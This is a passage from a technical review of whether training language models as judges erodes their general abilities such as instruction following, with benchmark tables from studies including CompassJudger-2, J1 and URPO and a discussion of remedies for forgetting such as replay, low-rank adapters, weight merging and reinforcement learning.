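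Some of the other gaps are too small to interpret. AIME 2025, a math competition and one of the two tests missing from the table, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. RISE-Judge-32B scored 10 points below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct because it solved two problems instead of five. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues warn that chance heavily affects accuracy on the 2024 edition, which is equally short. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 167 problems. CompassJudger-2-32B solved nine fewer of them than Qwen, which could easily be chance too.

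Only the CompassJudger-2 rows compare judges with their parent models, because its developers started from Qwen2.5-Instruct. On IFEval, the 7B judge met the constraints in 7 more prompts than its parent, and the 32B judge in 2 fewer. *MeditronFO* puts the margin of error of a single score at about 4 points on IFEval and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro. The changes on IFEval are within that margin at both sizes, but the 7B judge's 2.9-point drop on MMLU-Pro is outside it and is probably a real but small loss.

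The two judges also gained 4.5 and 7.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and made larger gains on Arena-Hard. CompassJudger-2 takes such gains as a sign that judging and general ability can strengthen each other. To assess that claim, we need to know what else went into the training.

### CompassJudger-2's training

The training set has four parts. The first is public judging data with critiques. The developers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redo the older judgments and kept the new ones that matched human labels. For newer data, they replaced the original judging prompts with templates from chat benchmarks, including Arena-Hard. The second part is answer pairs that came with only a preferred answer, for which the 72B model wrote judgments. The third is synthetic data on factual correctness and style, and the fourth is general instruction data from CompassJudger-1.

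For the pairs without critiques, the developers used rejection sampling. They generated eight judgments per item with the 72B model and kept only those that ended in the right choice. In each judgment, the model had to describe what the user wanted, list the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, reason about them and then choose. The small judge was thus trained on several different analyses that reached the same correct verdict.

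The developers also wanted the training to put more weight on the verdict itself. They gave a judgment a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and looked for the weights θ that maximize the expected reward. Since the reward depends only on the verdict token, they simplified the problem to raising the probability of the right token at that position. For one judgment, the final loss is

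L = − Σₜ≠ₖ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + max(0, γ − log p_θ(v⁺) + log p_θ(v⁻))

Here x is the judging prompt, k is the position of the verdict, v⁺ is the right verdict and v⁻ is a wrong one, both given the analysis before them. The sum is the ordinary SFT loss on the other tokens. The second term, the margin loss, penalizes the model until the right verdict is sufficiently more likely than the wrong one.

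The developers set the margin γ to 10, so the penalty disappears only when the right verdict is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the wrong one. If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, ordinary SFT adds 0.11 to the loss for that token, while the margin loss adds 7.8. The larger penalty offsets the small weight that ordinary SFT gives to a single verdict token.

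The judge trains in one pass over a fixed set of judgments, most of them from the 72B model, rather than learning from its own attempts. So although the developers derive this loss from reinforcement learning, the method is closer to SFT with extra emphasis on the verdict.

Adding the margin loss raised the 7B judge's average on the four judging benchmarks from 69.90 to 72.11. About two-thirds of that gain came from RMB, which rose from 68.13 to 73.90. Two alternative losses on the verdict token, one resembling DPO and one that rescales the probabilities, barely changed the average. The developers tested these losses only on judging, so the results don't show whether the margin loss helps or harms other abilities.

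### Which data preserved general ability

The developers also removed parts of the training data to see what each contributed. Without the general instruction data, the judge's general ability declined but its judging hardly changed. CompassJudger-1's ablation gave the same result. General data therefore seem to preserve the abilities that judge training does not cover, with little effect on judging.

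Removing the rejection-sampled judgments mainly hurt judging, especially on RMB. These judgments also improved results on GPQA Diamond and Arena-Hard, which is the best evidence in the paper that judging data can help with other tasks. However, their analyses came from a much larger 72B model of the same family, so the small judge may have benefited from that model's reasoning and knowledge rather than from practice at judging. Training a control on the 72B model's ordinary answers to the same questions would help separate these two explanations.

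CompassJudger-2's 13-point rise on Arena-Hard should be read with particular caution, because the model's training used the benchmark's own judging template. The model may have learned to write the kind of answer that scores well on the template's criteria, so the rise probably overstates the improvement for ordinary users.

### Other judges tested against their parents

Other before-and-after measurements are scarce. None of the studies described here reports IFEval scores for a chat model before and after plain SFT on judging data alone, the method used to build JudgeLM and Prometheus. The best-controlled results come from reinforcement learning.

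Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to decide whether answers to math problems were correct. They began with SFT on worked reasoning, which produced the parent model in the table below. They then sampled 16 solutions to each problem, half from the parent and half from another model, and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The judge wrote an analysis and a verdict, and was rewarded only if the verdict was right. As a control, they trained another copy of the parent to solve problems from the same set.

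| Test | Parent | Trained to judge | Trained to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.6 | 85.9 | 79.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.0 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.4 | 61.4 | 58.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 86.8 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |
| Average of five math tests | 74.0 | 75.9 | 76.1 |

The judge improved on all five general tests, even though this stage of its training included no general data. It also did better on them than the copy trained to solve problems, which trained for 250 steps, compared with the judge's 145. The gain on IFEval is about 29 prompts, probably more than chance would produce. This is strong evidence that judge training doesn't have to damage instruction following.

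A large gap in the study is that Duo and colleagues don't report how accurately the judge judges. They treat it as an intermediate stage toward a better problem solver. When they mixed judging and solving equally in that first stage, the final model scored 80.4 on IFEval, compared with 86.4 when judging and solving were separate stages. Mixing in other data therefore doesn't automatically preserve instruction following, and the kind of data matters.

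Training a model to judge can also improve how it acts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose between an expert's next step in a task and an alternative that the model had proposed itself. A correct choice earned the full reward, whatever reasoning led to it. In testing, the model had to produce each step itself. Its success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 50% to 62%, though results varied by several points between runs. A version trained only on household tasks had the highest average scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond among the models compared, including the original Qwen3-8B. Most of the gains on acting may come from familiarity with the tasks, but that can't explain the higher math and science scores.

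Training a base model to write critiques gave even larger gains. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 39.3 to 47.5 on MMLU-Pro and from 4.79 to 6.49 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Qwen's own Instruct version scored 39.5 and 5.49. As a base model, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had little instruction-following ability to lose.

### A loss that general data reversed

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest text-only example of a loss of general capability. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on up to three kinds of data, which were sets of answers to rank, math and coding problems, and open-ended instructions. For the ranking task, the reward ran from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse order. For open-ended instructions, the model scored its own answers. The table shows the effect of leaving out one kind of data.

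| Training data | AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | Math average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Ranking and reasoning | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| Ranking and instructions | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| All three | 44.84 | 35.66 | not listed |

When trained without instruction data, the model became a far better judge and improved at math, but lost 10 points on AlpacaEval. Adding instruction data raised its AlpacaEval score above where it started. As with RISE-Judge, a developer who measured only judging and math would have missed the drop in general capability.

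The experiment doesn't show that learning to judge caused the drop, because no model trained on ranking alone was tested for general capability. The reasoning data could equally be responsible. The same base model fell even further, to 14.53 on AlpacaEval, after ordinary SFT on a public instruction dataset, so large losses on open-ended tasks are not limited to judges.

The paper's headline result also overstates how well the two abilities combined. The abstract reports 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench for the unified model, but in the detailed results those scores come from different training mixtures. Lu and colleagues list no RewardBench score for the mixture of all three kinds of data. The mixture of ranking and instruction data is better evidence that one model can keep both abilities, since it scored 43.11 on AlpacaEval and 84.70 on RewardBench.

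### What SFT alone does

There is less evidence for SFT judges. CompassJudger-1-32B averaged 82.7 on the seven general tests that Yu and colleagues ran, compared with 83.1 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This suggests that an SFT judge trained partly on general data can keep most of its knowledge and reasoning, but the tests didn't cover instruction following, on which RISE-Judge did worst.

Besides the small SFT control described earlier, the *LLaVA-Critic-R1* experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT on 113,000 judgments with explanations and no general data, in three versions that updated different parts of the model. The model's average score on general visual questions fell from 58.6 to between 56.7 and 57.1, and its average on charts fell from 73.3 to between 71.1 and 71.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of SFT substantially degrades the model's other abilities.

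Much of that fall may come from the test prompt. The trained models had to reason before answering, while the parent's scores of 58.6 and 73.3 came from direct answers. When the untrained parent also had to reason first, it scored 57.4 on general questions and 72.9 on charts. Relative to those scores, SFT lowered performance by less than 1 point on general questions and by between 1 and 2 points on charts. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the score on general questions back to between 58.4 and 59.3.

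## Why judge training erodes other abilities and how methods limit it

A language model uses the same weights to judge answers, write letters and solve equations. The training loss covers only judging, so an update that improves verdicts lowers the loss even if it makes the model's other answers worse.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on the kind of data it handled before the new training. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the parent p₀ and the tuned model p_θ, averaged over earlier prompts x:

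forgetting = average over x of Σ_y p₀(y | x) · log( p₀(y | x) / p_θ(y | x) )

The sum runs over the possible outputs y, and the divergence is 0 only if both models give every output the same probability. Suppose a prompt forbids commas and the parent obeys with probability 0.9. If judge training lowers that to 0.5, the divergence, counting only whether the model obeys, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities changed, but finding out whether the model got worse requires a benchmark. The change can also be an improvement, as it was on IFEval for the judge that Duo and colleagues trained.

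Judge training often has a narrow target, with one template and a verdict of a few tokens. Because every training prompt asks for a verdict, a model that always gives one has the same loss as a model that gives one only when asked, so training does not favor the second behavior. Mixing in ordinary prompts would raise the loss of a model that always gives a verdict, which is probably one reason general data protect a judge's other abilities.

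A tuned model can end up following the second rule. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. Given only the greeting "Hello, world!", a tuned model answered with an amount of carbohydrate. When prompts had nothing to do with food, the parent models recognized this 98.8% of the time and the tuned models 22.6% of the time. These models are not judges, but they failed in a similar way to the safety monitor that kept flagging harmful requests when the prompt asked whether the user was French.

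### What fine-tuning does to instruction following

Most research on forgetting concerns fine-tuning in general. Unless noted, the experiments from here to the discussion of reinforcement learning did not involve judge training. They are evidence of what could happen to a judge and of which remedies are worth trying.

Tang and colleagues also compared 16 popular fine-tuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the models they were fine-tuned from. This comparison is missing for RISE-Judge. Eight had trained on worked math solutions and eight on coding. The math models rose from 11.3% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and fell from 71.3% to 52.7% on IFEval. The coding models rose from 20.1% to 55.5% on LiveCodeBench and fell from 75.0% to 45.1% on IFEval.

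On math problems with added requirements about form, the math models solved more problems than their parent models (65.0% against 40.6%) but met all the requirements less often (21.3% against 50.1%). Both changes can appear in a single answer. One math model found the correct remainder of a polynomial but called it R, although the prompt allowed only lowercase letters.

A teacher model's writing style may add to the damage. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions from the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 55.1% to 41.3%. They then had the two models take turns writing each solution, with the teacher supplying the technical steps and Qwen3-8B the connecting phrases. Training on these solutions raised the score to 62.9%.

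They blame the mismatch in style, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell, to 51.5%, when Qwen3-8B wrote the full solutions itself with the teacher's answer as a guide. Critiques from a teacher pose the same risk for a judge. Style may partly explain why o1-preview's explanations made a retrained JudgeLM less accurate.

### Whether gentler training avoids the loss

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting that researchers blame on SFT comes from carelessly chosen training settings. The two most important are the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, once with the settings that gave the best score on the task and once with a lower learning rate and smaller batches.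 The second model scored 1.0 point lower on the task but 9.3 points higher on a set of nine general abilities.

They suggest choosing settings by the sum

U = Δ_new + Δ_prior

where Δ_new is the change in accuracy on the new task and Δ_prior the change in average accuracy on the general tests. On a chemistry task, the settings with the highest U gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. Choosing by the new task alone gained another 2.2 points and cost another 7.1.

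Tang and colleagues found large losses in finished models, and Joshi and colleagues found that small changes to the training could have prevented some losses of this kind. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues measured how much the 16 published models had forgotten, but did not retrain them at lower learning rates to see how much of that was avoidable. Joshi and colleagues used smaller tasks and two passes over the data, and no one knows whether gentle settings would also allow a 45-point gain on AIME.

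Even in their own experiments, gentle settings sometimes failed. On questions from the US bar exam, the settings with the highest U raised scores by 23.3 points but lowered them by 9.9 elsewhere. When losses were capped at 3 points, SFT gained at most 7.3.

Judging is probably closer to the easier cases, because most parent models can already compare two answers and so have less to learn than a model being trained on law. This is a guess, since none of the judge studies described here reports how IFEval scores vary with the learning rate. Developers usually choose among versions of a judge by its judging score, which Joshi and colleagues warn against.

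Testing for retention needn't take much computation. After calibrating on the chemistry task, Joshi and colleagues found that three general tests (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful prompts) led to the same settings as all nine tests on the other two tasks. A simple search that tried 4 combinations of settings instead of 21 matched the full search on two tasks and fell 2.7 points of U short on the third. They found no way to avoid general tests altogether, since neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't.

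The losses were as uneven as RISE-Judge's scores. Most appeared on tasks where the model had to write its answer, such as IFEval, coding and math, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed fairly stable.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

A low learning rate throughout training can be too cautious. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes lowering it only when the model is making large errors. The method rests on a bound for the forgetting caused by one training step i:

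increase in loss on old tasks ≤ C₁ · ηᵢ · √Lᵢ + C₂ · ηᵢ² · Lᵢ

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate, Lᵢ is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The reasoning has two steps. The harm to old tasks depends on how far the weights move, which is the learning rate times the size of the gradient, and the gradient can't exceed a constant times √Lᵢ. Setting

ηᵢ = κ / √Lᵢ

keeps the leading term at the same size, C₁κ, throughout training. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

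The bound is an upper limit, and the paper does not claim that real forgetting comes close to it, so the case for the method depends on experiments. In the experiment below, two models learned facts about 200 invented authors. "General change" is the average change on four tests, including IFEval and MMLU.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | IFEval change | General change | Llama 3 8B: new facts | IFEval change | General change |
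|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.4 | −9.6 | 83.3% | −21.7 | −9.0 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8% | +3.1 | −1.5 | 69.5% | −6.2 | −1.4 |
| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.5 | +0.1 | 84.3% | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Low-rank adapter | 82.3% | −9.1 | −7.4 | 82.0% | −15.7 | −5.3 |
| Averaging with the parent | 82.5% | −37.8 | −15.7 | 80.8% | −50.0 | −20.2 |

The loss-adaptive rate kept the full gain on the new facts and avoided nearly all of the loss of general ability. The second row shows a drawback of training gently, since the low learning rate reduced the gain on the new task by 14 to 18 points.

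When training a judge, the method would take its smallest steps early on, because the training loss would be highest while the template and the teacher's phrasing are still unfamiliar. The paper tested the method on invented facts, chemistry and Galician, but not on judging.

### Replaying old behavior

Another remedy puts the old behavior back into the loss. Marek and colleagues train on

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

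where L_new is the loss on the new task, L_replay penalizes changes on text of the kind the model already knew, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the best version, L_replay is the KL divergence defined above, so the training directly limits forgetting. The general data in CompassJudger's training serve a similar purpose, but they reward reproducing a given answer, which may differ from what the parent would have written.

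Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the KL penalty, the model forgot almost nothing. When they replaced the penalty with replay, training the model to reproduce text from another model's training data, it forgot more than with no replay.

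The developers of most open models keep their training data private, but a model can generate a substitute. Llama 3.2, prompted with only its start-of-text token, produced passages resembling its original training data, and these worked as well as real documents in the KL penalty. The tests did not cover instruction following, so it is unknown whether replaying such passages would preserve the ability that IFEval measures.

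Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, did measure IFEval, using a simpler kind of replay. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on synthetic texts about clinical guidelines, with and without ordinary web text making up half of the training data. On the smaller dataset, the model scored 77.1% with the web text and 75.8% without it, compared with 79.7% before training. On the larger dataset, it scored 69.3% in both cases.

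Replay also works less well when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two versions of a model with 6 million parameters. One had first been trained on 20 tokens per parameter and learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had been trained on 17,000, and each improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, so the base models used for small judges may also have little spare capacity.

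The CompassJudger-2 results fit this idea, since only the smaller of its two judges got worse on MMLU-Pro. But that is a single pair of models, and learning to judge probably takes much less capacity than learning a language. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, replay also reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did.

### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the parent's weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the tuned matrix is

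W = W₀ + B·A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

People often assume that a smaller correction must disturb less. Recent results conflict:

| Experiment | Lost with full fine-tuning | Lost with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, four tasks in a row | 19.9 | 0.6 |
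| Qwen2.5-14B, clinical texts, smaller dataset | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, clinical texts, larger dataset | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, invented authors | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, invented authors | 9.0 | 5.3 |

The figures are average points lost on earlier tasks or general tests. The first row comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026), the next two from Abonizio and colleagues, and the last two from the paper on loss-adaptive rates. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in a model with 205 million parameters.

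In the BERT experiment, LoRA may have forgotten less than full fine-tuning because it never learned much about any of the tasks. After the fourth task, average accuracy was 59.5% with LoRA and 64.5% with full fine-tuning. Adding back what each version forgot gives its average accuracy right after learning each task, about 60% for LoRA and 79% for full fine-tuning. Always giving the more common answer would also score roughly 60% on these four two-way tasks. Pandey used the same low learning rate for both methods, which could explain why LoRA learned so little.

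The clinical experiment is closer to judge training because it used a chat model and measured IFEval. On the smaller dataset, LoRA cut the IFEval score from 79.7% to 68.6%, while full fine-tuning cut it to 75.8%. The model also learned slightly less about the guidelines with LoRA. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that a low-rank correction adds strong new directions to the weights, and that these directions interfere with unrelated tasks. On present evidence, developers can't assume that an adapter will protect a judge's other abilities.

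Qian and colleagues used LoRA adapters to specialize their 14B judge for new domains. They chose LoRA to preserve the judging skills the model had gained in earlier training. Their four benchmarks all test judging, so the results can't show whether LoRA protected other abilities.

An adapter does have one clear advantage. If the developer stores B·A separately, removing it restores the parent exactly.

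### Merging weights

In the Mixtral version of Prometheus 2, averaging the weights of a model trained to score single responses and a model trained to compare pairs worked better than training one model on both kinds of data. This is good evidence that merging models in this way reduces interference between the two forms of judging. Kim and colleagues did not test whether merging preserved instruction following, knowledge or coding.

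Simple arithmetic gives some reason to hope that it might. Write d_score and d_pair for the changes that training made to the parent's weights θ₀. The merged model is then

θ_final = θ₀ + α · d_score + (1 − α) · d_pair

If the two weight changes are the same length and point in unrelated directions, an equal mixture of the judges is only 0.71 times as far from the parent as either judge is. But Joshi and colleagues found that distance between weights predicts forgetting poorly. Both judges were also trained only on evaluation, so averaging them would not remove any harm that the two trainings had in common.

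A developer could instead average a judge's weights with its parent's. The last row of the table on invented authors shows results for this approach on a different task, where it caused more forgetting than any other method listed, with losses of 38 and 50 points on IFEval. This is surprising, because averaging moves the weights back toward the parent's. Each method's settings were chosen by accuracy on the new facts, which may have favored training so aggressive that averaging could not undo the damage. Developers should measure general ability after any merge.

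### Leaving the parent unchanged

Soft prompts avoid forgetting by leaving all the weights fixed. Janusko and colleagues feed the model the sequence

(p₁, …, p_m, e₁, …, e_n)

where e₁ to e_n represent the words of the judge prompt and p₁ to p_m are trained vectors that correspond to no words. They minimize the usual SFT loss over the score and the token that ends the output, changing only the p vectors. With m = 32 and Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 131,000 numbers.

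Removing the vectors restores the parent model with its other abilities intact. While the vectors are in use, the model may follow unfamiliar judging instructions worse than before, because the vectors, like fine-tuned weights, are trained on one kind of prompt and output. Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with human scores but did not test for this.

Tang and colleagues propose keeping both models. The tuned model answers first, and the parent then writes the final answer with the tuned model's answer in its prompt:

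final answer = f_parent(x, f_tuned(x), I)

where x is the user's prompt and I is an instruction to treat the first answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. For the math models, this gave 69.8% on IFEval (71.3% for the parents, 52.7% for the tuned models) and kept AIME at 53.8%. A judge could supply a critique and a verdict in this way and leave its parent to put them into the format the user wants. That would require running two models for every verdict, and the parent might overrule a correct one.

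### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The strongest results for general ability in judges came from reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation based on who writes the training text. The two losses are

L_SFT = − E[ log p_θ(y | x) ], with y written by a person or a teacher

L_RL = − E[ A(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) ], with y written by the model being trained

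where E denotes an average over prompts and outputs, and A(x, y) is positive if the output earned more reward than the model's other attempts at the same prompt. SFT pulls the model toward text that it might never have written. Reinforcement learning can only make some of its own outputs more likely and others less.

If a parent model ends 60% of its critiques of some pair with the right verdict, the smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the other 40% and keep the correct ones in their old proportions. The KL divergence from the parent is then log(1/0.6) = 0.51. If SFT instead made the model always write one particular 100-token critique from a teacher, and the parent gave each token a probability of 0.5, the divergence would be 100 × log 2 = 69. Real SFT on varied examples doesn't go that far, but it does push the model toward the teacher's particular wording.

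Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry and tool use with reinforcement learning and SFT, trying dozens of settings for each, and tested it on six general benchmarks, including IFEval. As the new skill improved, the general scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in math. How much a model forgot depended on how far it diverged from the parent model on the new task, and a curve fitted to that divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, divergence explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

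The same small experiment tested whether reinforcement learning itself limits forgetting. The network had to label each image of an even digit with any even digit and each image of an odd digit with any odd digit, so every image had several correct labels. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting seems to depend on how close the training targets are to the parent model's own outputs.

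Further experiments on the chemistry task tested two features of reinforcement learning separately: training on the model's own answers and learning from wrong answers. A model trained only on its own correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on both right and wrong answers from other models lost about as much as one trained with SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore did not explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

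Joshi and colleagues dispute that training on a model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, is what prevents forgetting. In several of their tests, SFT with gentle settings, such as a low learning rate, did nearly as well. Earlier researchers had reported heavy forgetting after training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, but when Joshi and colleagues tested that case, gentler SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss of other abilities. A low learning rate, like reinforcement learning, may limit forgetting by keeping the model's outputs close to its parent's.

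Training on the model's own outputs still helped on the harder task, the bar exam questions. Joshi and colleagues also tried self-distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see the correct solution. With this method, the model gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, a larger gain and a smaller loss than with SFT.

This suggests an alternative to full reinforcement learning that takes less compute. The parent model writes several critiques of each pair and is then trained on those that reach the right verdict. CompassJudger-2 filtered critiques this way, but a 72B model wrote them, so the small judges still learned from another model's text.

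### What reinforcement learning has done for judges

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of a judge with its parent model. Its training data consisted of 22,000 pairs of answers, 17,000 from ordinary user prompts and 5,000 from math problems. The worse answer in each pair responded to a distorted version of the user's prompt or, for math, reached a wrong result. The judge could reason at any length and received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. Every pair appeared in both orders.

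The next table compares their 8B judge with its parent and with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with DPO on the same data. The last two rows show consistent accuracy. FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge can tell which answer meets a set of constraints.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (parent) | EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | J1 8B (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
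| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 |

J1 improved on its parent in every row, while the DPO judge fell slightly below the parent in three rows. With a 70B parent, reinforcement learning raised the JudgeBench score from 48.6 to 60.0 and the FollowBenchEval score from 52.2 to 69.3. Adding a reward for giving the right verdict in both orders raised the 8B judge's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0 to 45.4.

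Whitehouse and colleagues chose among versions of J1 by accuracy on RewardBench, and their benchmarks all test judging. The column labeled IFEval in one table shows how well J1 chose between other models' answers to IFEval prompts. Checking whether an answer meets a constraint is a different skill from writing one that does, so J1's gains on these tests, though encouraging, don't measure how well it follows instructions itself.

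Whitehouse and colleagues name JudgeLRM and RM-R1 as judges that other groups were training with reinforcement learning at about the same time. *JudgeLRM* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself broaden what a judge is trained to produce. Its training used one fixed prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and then two scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. None of the comparisons described here includes general capability scores for JudgeLRM or RM-R1.

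*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later 8B judge trained to write and run code to check answers. When ranking several answers at once on RewardBench 2, the judge reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance.

Qian and colleagues trained a judge that writes out a simulated panel discussion. They used four rewards: for the verdict, for real changes of mind in the discussion, for discussing only when it helps, and for the format. The judge learned the format after about 50 steps, and training then shifted weight to the rewards still below their targets. Before this, the judge had gone through SFT on discussions written by other models. By Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning, that first stage carries a greater risk of forgetting than the reward-based training that followed. The main comparison leaves out Qwen3-14B, the model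 the judge was fine-tuned from.

The evidence on general ability therefore still comes mainly from Duo and colleagues and *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, whose judges improved, and from Lu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues' model got worse at open-ended instructions until they added ordinary instructions to its training.

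## When the loss matters to someone using a judge

Losing the ability to hold a conversation or write poems doesn't matter to someone who uses a model only to grade answers. The parent model is also still available. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes a system that uses both the parent and an adapted model. The adapted model, which is the parent with a low-rank adapter, chooses among fixed options in a single step. If its confidence is low, the system turns the adapter off, the parent writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and the adapted model decides again with that reasoning in its prompt.

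On the other hand, a judging prompt is an instruction, so a judge that no longer follows instructions can't apply a new rubric, switch to a new output format or write a critique on request. Its owner could use the parent model for those jobs, but would lose whatever the judge training had added.

Some abilities that seem unrelated to judging also matter. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial service that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Jev stayed within about 2 points of GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, when the text alone was enough to reach a verdict, as in judging chat quality. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on math and 28 on logic puzzles. Jev's training is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it caused these gaps. Still, anyone who wants a judge for math or code should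 check its ability in that area.

### A fixed rubric and a changing one

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a fixed, high-volume task with demands similar to those of grading model answers. When a home-care agency has a shift to fill, a model decides for each caregiver whether to offer them the shift. One shift can require 1,000 of these yes-or-no decisions.

While the policy was changing, Wang kept it in the prompt of a commercial model, GPT-5.4-nano. With an early version of the prompt, the model approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and changing one line raised that to 40. Once the policy settled, Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 11,621 of the commercial model's recorded decisions.

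| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a professional scheduler | 70.5% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| Unusable outputs | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Median response time | 14.9 s | 2.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions | not listed | $0.19–0.38 | $1.90–7.70 |

The accuracy figures are based on one scheduler's judgments of 192 cases, and the small model had not yet been deployed. It approved 27.3% of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for GPT-5.4-nano, so an agency that worries most about wrong approvals might keep the larger model. Wang didn't test which other abilities the small model kept, but that hardly matters for this job, because every prompt requires the same kind of decision in the same format.

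Even with a fixed rubric, the inputs can change. The fine-tuned judges in *Auditing Failure Attribution* always answered the same question, but they failed on many logs that continued past their original end.

A company that reviews its customer-service assistant every month may need different abilities from its judge as the reviews change. In March, the judge might score answers from 1 to 5 for completeness. In April, it might have to favor short answers and give a yes-or-no verdict for each policy. In May, it might also have to write a critique for the people who write the assistant's instructions.

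| Ability | Fixed rubric, high volume | Criteria that change each month |
|---|---|---|
| Applying one standard consistently | Needed | Needed |
| Knowledge and reasoning | As much as the answers require | As much as the answers require |
| Reading an unfamiliar rubric | Not needed | Needed |
| Changing output format | Not needed | Needed |
| Writing a critique | Only if someone will use it | Needed in May |
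| General conversation | Not needed | Not needed |

The company could retrain its judge every month, but it would need new labels each time. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small number of labels helps. The study compared ways of adapting four open models to labels from 17 sources of answer pairs, some from people and some from AI models or benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for the three Qwen models.

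| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
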